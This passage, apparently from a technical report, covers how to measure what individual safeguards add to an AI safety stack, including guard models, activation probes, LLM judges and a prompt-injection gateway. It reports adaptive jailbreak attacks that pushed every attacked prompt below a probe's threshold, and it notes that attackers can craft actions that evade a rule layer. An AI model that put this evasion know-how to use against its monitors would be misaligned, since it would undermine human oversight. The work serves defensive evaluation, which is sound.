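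A developer choosing one safeguard from the results on the first attack family would pick the guard model. The refusal prompt looks best on the second family, although it had no effect on the first. It also refuses more harmless prompts, 39% compared with the guard model's 26%, so neither comparison is at an equal false-alarm rate. An attacker who could use both families would use whichever one worked, and a safeguard's gain against that attacker may be smaller than its gain against either family alone.

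One finding did hold for both families. The φ of the 15 pairs without the guard model was not meaningfully above the control φ, which was 0.296 under the second family.

### What happened to the probes

On unmodified prompts, the middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, and at its chosen threshold it blocked 89 of the 100 harmful prompts. That block rate overstates what the probe added, because Vicuna alone produced the harmful behaviour for only 7% of the unmodified harmful prompts. Adding the probe reduced this to 3%.

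The probe blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first family produced against it on Vicuna. On average, they scored 66.4 lower than their plain versions. The probe blocks prompts that score above −5.2, and the highest-scoring attacked prompt reached only −10.5, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have blocked any of them. The existing threshold already wrongly blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

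On Llama 2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. These were the behaviours for which the attack hadn't found a prompt that evaded the probe. The probe added little protection on them, because the attack on Llama 2 without the probe had succeeded on only one of the 48.

The early-layer probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.643, but it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.866. It seems to have learned mainly to recognise the kind of text. A developer could mistake that for harm detection if the harmful and harmless test cases came from different sources.

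These results don't show that all probes fail under attack. The simulated attacker could check prompts against the probe itself and never risked losing an account. An outsider who sees only that a request failed might need many more tries.

### What a gain on fixed cases is worth

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports much larger gains from stacking. It used the same 100 behaviours, and Vicuna was one of its two main target models. One guard model reduced attack success by an average of 79.9%. Adding a second raised the reduction to 86.7%, and a third raised it to 94.2%. The third guard therefore stopped more than half of the attacks that the first two let through.

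These safeguards differed from those in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, so the contrast reflects the safeguards as well as how the attacks worked. Luo and Han chose their five main attacks by testing them on models with no added safeguards, because picking attacks that beat certain defences would bias the comparison against those defences. They acknowledge that this approach could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They later confirmed large reductions on two newer models and a different set of harmful requests, but with the same five attacks.

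Such gains are useful evidence about people who copy published attacks and give up when these fail. They don't show that the third guard would stop half of the remaining attacks from someone who knew it was there. Even among fixed attacks, the gain can vary widely. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time with or without the likelihood filter. The filter reduced the success rate of one ready-made attack from 32% to zero, but that of the first adaptive family only from 74% to 72%.

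To measure a gain against an adaptive attacker, the developer has to attack the baseline stack, then attack the stack with the candidate added, with the same effort each time. Reusing the first set of attacks for the second test would bring back the bias towards the candidate. The developer also has to repeat each test, because two attacks on an unchanged stack will give somewhat different results.

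Strong safeguards make this comparison difficult. All seven safeguards together let through none of 300 attempts on Llama 2, which Alotaibi and Ahmed report as no successful attack within their search budget, not as a leak of zero. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on defending agents against prompt injection, likewise says of an adaptive attack that got no useful feedback that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". When neither stack leaks, the measured gain is zero whether the candidate is valuable or useless. φ doesn't help either, since it is undefined for a safeguard that never fails and very unstable for one that almost never does.

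A measure of effort can still distinguish such stacks, provided the attackers eventually get something through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure effort. Red-teamers try to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many requests each person has completed against the time spent. A developer could draw this curve with and without a candidate and express the gain as extra hours per completed request. In the table of retries above, B's gain in success rate almost disappears after 200 tries, but B still more than triples the average effort.

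Clymer and colleagues have the red team attack refusal training and the classifiers together. They assess account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when a ban would have occurred and adds to their recorded time. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get around a ban. This method gives credit to a candidate that flags suspicious users sooner, even if it blocks nothing itself.

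Britain's AI Security Institute, which collaborated on that paper, summarises the method in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as evaluating components separately and then combining the results. A similar-sounding approach failed in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, but the components that Clymer and colleagues separate mostly add time between attempts. Adding up delays is safer than predicting whether one prompt will get past several classifiers, although the estimate for bans must still be realistic.

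Alotaibi and Ahmed's percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and the attacks used single prompts instead of conversations. The safeguards around the strongest current models are also much harder to beat. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends that developers reassess safeguards regularly as new jailbreaks appear. Reassessing a candidate's marginal gain means attacking the stack again with and without the candidate, since a new attack may weaken the baseline and the candidate by different amounts.

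## Can a safeguard that adds nothing be removed?

A safeguard that adds no marginal gain to a stack may still be needed if another safeguard is removed. Suppose a model with no safeguards answers every harmful request, and a developer has two identical classifiers under a veto rule. Either one alone cuts the miss rate from 100% to 10%, and adding the second changes nothing because it misses exactly the same requests. The developer can remove either classifier without raising the miss rate, but removing both because each adds nothing to the other would bring the miss rate back to 100%.

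### Three ways to assign credit

A third safeguard, C, is a narrow filter that catches 5% of harmful requests, all of which A misses. The three safeguards together catch 95%. The table shows three ways to credit them, in percentage points of harmful requests caught.

| | A | Copy of A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if installed first | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Gain if installed last | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 45 | 45 | 5 |

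The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. A safeguard's Shapley value is the average number of points it adds over every order in which the developer could install the stack. A adds 90 points in the half of the orders where it comes before its copy, and none in the other half. Shapley values always add up to the total for the whole stack, which is 95 here.

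The gain from installing a safeguard first is useful to a developer who has no safeguards yet and can run only one. It also shows how much protection would remain if every other safeguard failed. The gain from installing it last shows what the developer would lose by switching off that safeguard while the others keep running. This figure applies to only one removal at a time, because once A is removed, its copy's gain rises from 0 to 90.

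Shapley values are a poor guide to which safeguard to remove, though they could help a company divide credit or a budget among the teams that built the safeguards. If a developer had to drop one of these three and chose the one with the lowest Shapley value, they would drop C, which would double the miss rate from 5% to 10%. Dropping either A or its copy instead would leave the miss rate at 5%.

### Correlated predictors

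Statisticians have the same problem when they ask how important one variable is to a prediction. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values with a measure called LOCO, for "leave out covariates". LOCO is the increase in prediction error when the best model without a variable replaces the best model with it, so it corresponds to the gain from installing a safeguard last. In a linear model,

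LOCO = β² × (the variance of the variable that the other variables can't predict),

where β is the variable's coefficient. Take a variable with a β of 2 and a variance of 1. If it is unrelated to the others, its LOCO is 4. If it has a correlation of 0.9 with one other variable, only 19% of its variance is unpredictable and its LOCO falls to 0.76. A perfect copy has a LOCO of zero, however large β is. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion", because a reader might wrongly infer that the outcome doesn't depend on the variable. They accept that zero is the correct answer to whether dropping the variable would hurt the prediction.

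Verdinelli and Wasserman disagree with other statisticians' suggestion that Shapley values solve the problem by giving two identical variables the same positive credit. If ten variables are identical and only one affects the outcome, each gets a tenth of the credit, so the important variable looks minor and the other nine look useful. They cite a 2020 paper, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, which points out that adding a perfect copy of a variable changes the Shapley values without changing any prediction. In the table, A's value would be 90 without its copy. They also object that the average covers many poor models that nobody would use, and that a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 has no clear meaning.

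Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by its second factor, which leaves β² in a linear model. This suits a scientist who wants to know what the outcome depends on. A developer deciding whether to remove a safeguard should use the original LOCO, because the protection lost depends on what the other safeguards catch.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance in a similar way for other measures, including the AUC. It subtracts the best performance achievable without a variable from the best achievable with it, so each set of variables has its own best model. The equivalent for safeguards is to remove one and retune the thresholds of the rest, so that both stacks have the same false-alarm rate. A test that keeps the old thresholds will exaggerate the loss from removing the safeguard.

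Both papers also apply their measures to groups of variables. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest removing a variable together with the one most correlated with it, then expanding the group one variable at a time. Yang's counts show how much grouping can matter. Under the strict count, the rule layer and all four judges together miss 2 of the 560 harmful actions.

| Layers removed | Harmful actions missed, of 560 |
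|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Any one judge | 2–4 |
| Any three judges | 7–14 |
| All four judges | 78 |
| Rule layer | 19 |

Removing only the rule layer adds 17 misses, while removing any single judge adds at most 2. But removing all four judges adds 76. A developer who discarded all four because each added almost nothing would cause far more misses than one who discarded the rule layer.

### What happens to the traffic

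The effect of removing a safeguard from a cascade also depends on what happens to the cases it used to decide. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied BARBICAN, their research group's gateway that screens an AI agent's calls to outside tools for prompt injection. They ran it on 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. The earlier stages sent 7,453 borderline prompts to a neural classifier, which the researchers switched off in three ways.

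| What the gateway does with borderline prompts | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Allows them, subject to a later check | 674 |
| Leaves them unresolved, which usually means blocking them | 135 |
| Treats them as malicious | 12 |

The gateway missed 673 more attacks in the first case and caught 12 more in the last, which is BARBICAN's own fallback when the classifier is unavailable.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the classifier in place but replaced its output with a constant "malicious" or a constant "benign". They found that its output could affect only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. The gateway's rules blocked every other borderline prompt regardless of the classifier's output. Even a perfect classifier could therefore do no better on this benchmark than one that always outputs "malicious". The developers could remove the classifier without losing any detections, but only if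 the gateway then blocks the borderline prompts. The researchers also sampled 19 layered defences and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating a component to measure its contribution, but what happened to the component's traffic was fully stated for only one.

### Redundancy as insurance

A copy of A has no marginal gain as long as A keeps working as it did in the test. Updates can change how A works without the developer's knowledge. When Yang requested verdicts from Claude Opus 5, an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a log field recording which model had responded. Versions can also differ greatly in how many harmful actions they miss. Under the lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one run and 38 in another. A safeguard that seemed redundant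 beside the older Sonnet might catch many of the newer one's misses.

Changing the protected model can matter even more. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents acting as operators in safety-critical control rooms. In one configuration, the same set of guardrails reduced attack success by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini and increased it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. This may be because the guardrails respond to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, and Haiku put more of its harmful output in ordinary prose.

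Changing another safeguard in the stack can also change what a component adds. In an earlier version of BARBICAN, the neural classifier could have released 4,735 prompts, 3,309 of them harmless, so its accuracy mattered. After the developers removed benchmark entries from a separate store of known patterns, the classifier could release only 147 prompts, none of them harmless. An update with the opposite effect could make a useless component important again.

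Attackers can also change which safeguard looks redundant. The refusal prompt, for example, had opposite results against Alotaibi and Ahmed's two families of attacks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the share of refusals that came from the guard rather than the model ranged from 0% to 99% across test settings.

A developer can keep a safeguard available without running it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend holding some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, for example if AI systems begin to resist shutdown. A redundant classifier held in reserve raises no false alarms and uses almost no computation, but it helps only if somebody notices the change in conditions and switches the classifier on in time.

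### Common causes

Insurance of this kind fails if the same event disables both safeguards, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a maintenance error, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to it, such as the same design, software, staff or location.

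The most widely used model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, has a single parameter. The beta factor (β, unrelated to the regression coefficient above) is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable the other components as well. Suppose each of two safeguards breaks silently at a rate λ, and the developer tests and repairs them at intervals of τ. A safeguard that breaks at a random time stays broken for half an interval on average, so it is out of service for about λτ/2 of the time. For both to be out,

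share of time ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers failures with a common cause. With λτ = 0.02, a single safeguard is out of service 1% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for two and three safeguards.

| β | Two safeguards, both out | Three safeguards, all out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013% | 0.0002% |
| 5% | 0.062% | 0.050% |
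| 10% | 0.111% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Even with a β of 5%, a third safeguard adds almost no protection against outages. Extra copies don't reduce the second term, but testing twice as often halves it.

IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and shutdown devices. Language-model judges may overlap far more in the harmful actions they miss. If two judges each miss a share p of harmful actions, the same model gives a joint miss rate of ((1 − β)p)² + βp. Two of Yang's judges each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%, which implies a β of about 46%. The comparison is loose because the standard concerns equipment failures, and some of the judges' overlap may come from actions that are hard for any judge.

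β therefore depends on the kind of failure. A and its copy have a β of 100% for misses, but if they run on separate servers, their β for outages may be low. The copy protects against a crashed server and not against a jailbreak that gets past A. A rule filter that runs separately from A and catches different requests could help with both.

Coupling factors can be hard to identify. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the protected model to be one, since all seven of their safeguards were built around it, but their results didn't establish that it was. Testing this would require changing the protected model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

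When inspectors find a deficiency that could have affected a whole group of redundant components, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raise both the faulty component's failure probability and the estimated probability of a common-cause failure in the group. Developers could copy this practice. A jailbreak that beats one judge should reduce their confidence in the others until somebody has tried it on them.

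### The case for removal

The benefit of a redundant safeguard can be small. If A is out of service 1% of the time and every harmful request gets through during those outages, the average miss rate is 10.9%. Adding the copy, with a β of 5% for outages, lowers the rate to 10.06%, a reduction of less than one percentage point, while doubling the computation. The average understates the benefit if attackers can detect or cause an outage. If the system blocks all requests while A is down, the copy prevents no harm, but it keeps the service available to legitimate users.

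An exact copy of A adds no false alarms, but most redundant safeguards aren't exact copies, so they can add some. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, adding six safeguards to the guard model hardly reduced the leak but more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Those refusals happen every day, even though the extra safeguards help only when something else fails.

Redundancy can also make people more confident than they should be. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if the failures were perfectly correlated. Someone who sees only a list of ten techniques can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

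A redundant safeguard can also break without anyone noticing, because the stack's results barely change. BARBICAN's classifier had a fault in how it split text into tokens, and its AUC was 0.39, worse than random scoring. Repairing the fault raised its AUC to 0.86, but the gateway's recall fell slightly, from 80.7% to 80.3%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş note that the classifier's lack of influence didn't show up in any of the system's overall metrics. A developer who keeps a safeguard as insurance has to test it separately, because it may already be broken when the other safeguards fail.

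### Disabling each safeguard in turn

A developer can find out which failures a redundant safeguard protects against by measuring its gain again with other safeguards disabled. Yang's strict counts give several of these gains with GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

| Layers already running | Missed without GPT-5.5, of 560 | Missed with GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and three Claude judges | 4 | 2 | 2 |
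| Three Claude judges (rule layer disabled) | 32 | 19 | 13 |
| Rule layer (all Claude judges disabled) | 78 | 10 | 68 |
| None | 560 | 55 | 505 |

If the developer reported a single number, it would be 2 for the marginal gain or 505 for the standalone result. The middle rows are more informative. GPT-5.5 adds little while everything works, a moderate amount if the rules fail, and a great deal if a problem at Anthropic disables all three Claude judges.

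The third row is necessary because when only one Claude judge is disabled, two others can still catch what it would have caught. The developer should therefore also disable whole groups of safeguards that share a coupling factor. The NRC describes such groups as components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For safeguards, the shared factor might be a base model, training data or a hosting provider. The NRC also warns that uncertainty in its models can lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure.

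If a system has seven safeguards, testing a candidate with all of them running and then with each one disabled in turn takes 16 stacks, plus two more for each group disabled together. Computing exact Shapley values for all eight safeguards would take 256 stacks. Each row of results should include the change in false alarms and how the system handles the disabled safeguard's traffic.

The developer should then repeat the table on shifted data, meaning cases unlike those used to build the safeguards. On Yang's two in-house corpora, the rule layer and a single judge together missed an average of 1.3% of harmful actions. On the external cloud corpus, they missed 5.7%, which leaves more for another judge to catch. The cloud rules that added nothing to three judges would still reduce the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62 in the row where every judge is disabled.

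The weight each row deserves depends on how often its conditions occur. If the rule layer were out of service 1% of the time, GPT-5.5's average gain over the full stack would rise only from 2 to about 2.1 catches, which hardly justifies running GPT-5.5. But an attacker who knows the rules can write actions that match none of them, and for those actions the rule layer is effectively always disabled. A safeguard with no gain in any row, on either kind of data, is reasonable to remove, provided the developer rebuilds the table before removing another.

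## What data and how many cases does a fair test need?

Such decisions often rest on very few cases. Of the 560 harmful actions in Yang's set, the other layers together missed only four, so only those four could have shown whether GPT-5.5 adds anything to the full stack.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer first has to hold the baseline constant, including every component's version, prompt and threshold, and the rule that combines them. For a model that another company hosts, this includes logging which version handled each call. The substitute version of Opus that Yang found in the logs had judged 79% of the harmful actions in the external cloud corpus, but only 32% of those in the corpus used to tune the rules. Differences in results between the two corpora could therefore be partly due to the change in version. Yang also compared new verdicts from a DeepSeek judge with older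 ones from an unrecorded version. The miss rate was about 8% both times, but the false-alarm rate fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. Small changes in prompt wording may explain some of that fall.

The cases in a fair test contain no hints that real traffic lacks. The actions in Yang's tests came with human-written descriptions that often named the threat. On the external corpus, the DeepSeek judge missed 7 of 87 harmful actions without the description and none with it. A developer should also run each safeguard in the test as it will run in deployment, because about one verdict in ten changed when Yang had the Claude judges assess actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten.

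Every safeguard should then score every case, even after another safeguard has blocked it. A deployed stack often stops at the first block, so its logs lack the later safeguards' verdicts on blocked cases. The developer needs those verdicts to match false alarms. If the baseline's threshold is changed so that it blocks fewer cases, the developer must know whether the candidate would catch the cases it releases. If a safeguard changes the model's input, as a refusal prompt does, the developer has to run each assembled stack instead.

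Weights and thresholds should come from separate data, and there has to be enough of it. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their thresholds so that each adjustable safeguard blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, which were in neither the test set nor the probes' training data. That 1% is only eight instructions, so even on new instructions of the same kind, the true block rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2%.

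### Only the baseline's misses are informative

Suppose a baseline misses 20 of 1,000 harmful test cases, or 2%. Under a veto rule, the candidate can improve the outcome only on those 20. If it catches 6, it stops an estimated 30% of the harmful cases that get past the baseline, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

The same result can look much more precise when reported as a change in recall. Six extra catches in 1,000 cases raise recall by 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.3. That interval is narrow in absolute terms, but its upper end is about six times its lower end.

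The number of misses m needed for an interval of plus or minus w around an expected catch rate q is approximately

m = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / w².

With q = 0.3 and w = 0.1, m is about 81. A baseline that misses 2% of harmful cases produces 81 misses in about 4,050 harmful cases, and one that misses 0.5% produces that many in about 16,200. Adding easy cases that the baseline always catches doesn't narrow the interval.

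Yang's counts show how much the uncertainty varies within one test set. The three-judge baseline here is the strongest of the four under the strict count, which treats a referral to human review as a miss. The last row uses the lenient count for a baseline that includes GPT-5.5.

| Candidate | Baseline misses | Caught | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer, strict count | 19 | 17 | 67% to 99% |
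| Fourth judge, strict count | 19 | 0 | 0% to 18% |
| Rule layer, lenient count | 5 | 3 | 15% to 95% |

The first two intervals don't overlap, so 19 misses are enough to distinguish these two candidates. We can learn almost nothing about the rule layer from five misses. On the corpus the developers had used to tune the rules, the rule layer paired with any single judge missed none of the 129 harmful actions. That result is compatible with a true joint miss rate of up to 2.8%, and Yang reports only bounds for those pairs.

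The developer also needs enough harmless cases. A stack that raises no false alarms on 379 harmless actions, the number in Yang's data, could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms. Measuring how much a candidate raises the rate takes more cases. Even with 10,000, if the candidate adds 5 false alarms, the true increase could be anything from 0.02 to 0.12 percentage points. Harmless cases are usually much easier to collect than harmful ones that a strong baseline misses.

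### McNemar's test for paired verdicts

Two stacks tested on the same cases should be compared case by case. Candidate A from the first section catches 55 of the baseline's 100 misses, and candidate B catches 70. Whether that difference could be due to chance depends on how many misses only one of them catches.

| Caught by both | Only by A | Only by B | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 45 | about 0.1 |
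| 40 | 15 | 30 | about 0.04 |
| 55 | 0 | 15 | 0.00006 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the cases on which the two candidates disagree. If A and B were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to favour A as B. In the last row, all 15 favour B. The exact p-value comes from the binomial distribution. In large samples, (b − c)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of cases favouring each candidate, approximately follows the chi-square distribution used for the likelihood-ratio test.

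Alotaibi and Ahmed used the exact test to compare attacks on unprotected Vicuna with attacks on Vicuna protected by the aggregator. Out of 300 pairs of attempts, the attack succeeded only without the aggregator in 43 and only with it in 15, which gives a p of 0.0003. An unpaired comparison of the two success rates, 74% and 65%, would have given a p of about 0.01. They pooled their three runs into one test because reporting the smallest of three p-values would roughly triple the risk of a false positive.

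McNemar's test is nearly useless for comparing a baseline with the same baseline plus a candidate that can only block additional requests. The combined stack keeps every catch the baseline makes, so six extra catches are always significant (p = 0.03), even if the candidate blocks requests at random. Once the developer has matched the two stacks' false-alarm rates, the stack with the candidate can lose catches as well as gain them, and the test becomes meaningful.

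### How the cases were chosen

*Pivotal evaluation of the accuracy of a biomarker* recommends a design that avoids most selection problems. Medical researchers collect specimens from a relevant group before anyone knows who has the disease. They then choose cases and controls from that group at random and measure the marker without knowing which is which. A developer could similarly store a sample of traffic, have people label it, and score it with safeguards that have no access to the labels. But harmful requests are so rare that developers usually take shortcuts that can bias the measured gain.

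One shortcut is to label only flagged cases. Suppose reviewers find 180 harmful requests among those the baseline flagged and 18 more among those only the candidate flagged. Adding the candidate raises recall by a tenth, because the unknown total number of harmful requests cancels out of the ratio 198/180. But reviewers can't tell whether recall rose from 90% to 99% or from 9% to 9.9%. *Sample size calculations for comparative studies of medical tests* (Alonzo, Moskowitz and Pepe, 2002) adapts its sample sizes to studies with this limitation, where the definitive test is too invasive for patients with no positive result.

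Counting the unflagged cases as harmless is worse, because harmful requests that every safeguard misses then drop out of the calculation and the stack's recall comes out as 100%. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* describes the same error in screening trials that use two tests in series. If both tests miss a person's disease and it doesn't become apparent during follow-up, the researchers count that person as healthy.

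Alonzo treats the unverified cases as missing data, which allows a correction if a case's chance of being verified depends only on things the researchers recorded. A developer can meet this condition by labelling a random sample of the unflagged traffic. If reviewers label one unflagged request in 1,000, each harmful request they find counts as about 1,000, so a single one can change the estimate greatly. It is therefore better to label a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold and give each of those less weight.

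Another shortcut is to collect harmful cases by attacking the baseline. Suppose half of the harmful cases in a test set got past the baseline, compared with 2% of harmful requests in real traffic. A candidate that catches 30% of those misses raises recall by 15 points on the test set but by only 0.6 points in traffic. The developer can avoid this inflation by multiplying the share of misses the candidate catches by the baseline's miss rate on representative cases. This doesn't fix the earlier problem that the attackers had no reason to evade the candidate.

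Cook describes a related problem in cardiology, where researchers sometimes evaluate a new marker only in patients whom the old model put at intermediate risk. A reclassification score for that group can be large and statistically significant even if the marker adds nothing. The score can be corrected, but only with data on patients at every level of risk. A developer who tests a candidate only on cases the baseline found borderline faces a similar problem.

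Discarding disputed cases also changes the test. For the external corpus, a person relabelled 224 actions that a language model had helped to create and label. The new labels differed from the originals on 31 actions, which the corpus's creators dropped. Yang acknowledges that this favours clear cases, so the measured miss rates may not hold for ambiguous actions.

### Harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones

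Developers often pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar. Such pairs help find false alarms, but they can greatly exaggerate a candidate's gain. If every harmless case has the same baseline score as its harmful partner, the baseline's AUC on the test set is 0.5, however well it works in practice.

For example, the baseline from the section on correlation has an AUC of 0.921, and the candidate whose scores are uncorrelated with the baseline's has an AUC of 0.802. In representative data, adding the candidate raises the AUC from 0.921 to 0.950, a gain of 0.029. In the matched data, adding it raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.802, a gain of 0.302, which is about ten times as large.

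*Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) found that matching made the gain from a new marker look 2 to 10 times as large as it was. Matching also made the marker look worse when used alone, and in some examples it reversed the ranking of two markers. The paper's correction combines the matched sample with data on the risk factors in the whole population.

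Matching can be useful. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that it is often the most efficient way to choose cases using known risk factors, although it "greatly complicates" estimating what a marker adds to those factors. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs*, found that it makes most measures of improvement more precise when the matched patients come from a larger study group. A developer could use this design if the candidate is too expensive to run on all traffic. The candidate would score only the matched sample, and the baseline's scores on all traffic would show how well the baseline performs.

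Researchers can also enrich a test set with harmful cases without matching. If the cases within each class are representative, this doesn't change the ROC curve, because recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one class. But it does change precision. A safeguard with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a precision of 99.9% when half the cases are harmful and about 8% when one in 10,000 is. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* therefore warns against calculating predictive values (the medical term for measures such as precision) from studies in which researchers set the share of diseased people.

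Predicted risks also need correcting. In this example, the odds of harm in the test set are about 10,000 times those in traffic, so a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 0.09%. A logistic model's slopes remain valid, but the developer has to lower its intercept by ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

### Cases that share a template or an author

All of the intervals above assume that the cases are independent. Prompts built from the same jailbreak template often succeed or fail together, and so do repeated attempts at the same harmful behaviour. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 300 attempts on each system were three runs at the same 100 behaviours, and on bare Vicuna the average correlation between runs was 0.62. For groups of m cases with correlation r, the equivalent number of independent cases is

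effective cases = total cases / (1 + (m − 1)r),

which here is 300/2.24, or about 134. The 95% interval for the 74% success rate therefore widens from 69–79% to about 67–81% if we want to generalise to other behaviours.

The aggregator's p-value of 0.0003 also assumes that the 300 pairs are independent, so it may be too small. Pairing removes some of the dependence, because a hard behaviour is hard for both systems.

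A developer can allow for such groups by resampling them whole. If the cases come from 50 templates, the computer draws 50 templates at random, allowing repeats, includes every case from each one, and recalculates the gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the interval. If one author wrote several templates, the developer should resample authors instead.

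Shared templates can weaken the evidence substantially. Suppose the 20 misses in the earlier example came from ten templates, two from each, and the candidate caught both cases from three templates and none from the rest. It caught 6 of 20, but the evidence is closer to 3 of 10, for which the exact interval is 7% to 65%. Resampling works poorly with so few templates, and the only good remedy is to collect cases from more templates.

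Yang's bootstrap resamples individual actions as if they were independent, but the project's own team wrote many of them, so its intervals may be too narrow. A similar problem arises if a developer puts cases from the same template in both the tuning set and the test set, because the measured gain will then partly reflect how well the thresholds fit that template.

### Graders that share a model with a safeguard

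A person or a model has to decide which cases are harmful. If that grader uses the same model as one of the safeguards, the two will probably make some of the same mistakes.

Suppose a judge misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a grader built on the same model labels 60 of those 100 as harmless. The test set then appears to contain 940 harmful requests, of which the judge misses 40, so its miss rate looks like 4.3% instead of 10%. A candidate that catches 50 of the 100 misses might get credit for only 20, with the other 30 counted as false alarms.

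Labelling errors can also create a false gain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests labelled harmful are actually harmless, and the baseline correctly allows them. A candidate that shares the grader's model may flag all 20, and these would wrongly count as harmful requests that the baseline missed and the candidate caught. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe was somewhat exposed to this problem, because GPT-4o wrote its training conversations and labelled its test cases.

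Labelling errors can also make unrelated safeguards look correlated. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests labelled harmful are actually harmless, and two safeguards each miss 5% of the other 980, with independent errors. If both safeguards correctly allow the 20 harmless requests, those count as joint misses. The measured joint miss rate would then be 2.2% instead of 0.25%, and φ would be 0.28 instead of zero.

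Even a grader that shares no model with a safeguard adds noise. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader was called twice on the same input, its harmful-or-not labels differed 4.7% of the time. If two stacks gave the same 1,000 answers, that would produce about 47 apparent differences between them, far more than the 6 extra catches in the earlier example. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by giving identical texts the same label and taking the majority of five judgments.

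Their grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader, from a different developer, labeled 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as harmless would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the systems they tested.

Repeated judgments don't remove a bias they share. In a sample of 80 responses on which all five votes agreed, a human annotator agreed with the grader on 63. A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of cases, including some that every safeguard allowed, without telling them which safeguards fired.

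### What to state when claiming a gain

A reader needs the following to judge whether a candidate really improved a stack:

- The baseline's components, prompts, thresholds and combination rule, with the model version that served each call. Yang recommends making this log a requirement.
- Where the cases came from, which ones the researchers discarded or matched, and whether anyone had used them to train, tune or attack a safeguard.
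- How many harmful cases the baseline missed and how many of those the candidate caught, with an interval. "6 of 20" is much more informative than "30%".
- Recall and false alarms for both stacks at the same false-alarm rate, and the number of harmless cases.
- The results with referrals to human review counted as catches and as misses, which Yang also recommends as a requirement.
- How many templates, behaviours or authors the cases represent, and whether the interval allows for these groups.
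- Who or what labelled the cases, which models the grader shares with the safeguards, and how often people disagreed with it.
- For adaptive attacks, the effort spent on each stack and the results with no safeguard.
- Every safeguard's verdict on every case. Yang published these for all 1,119 actions while withholding the text of the dangerous ones, so readers can recalculate the gains without getting a collection of attacks.
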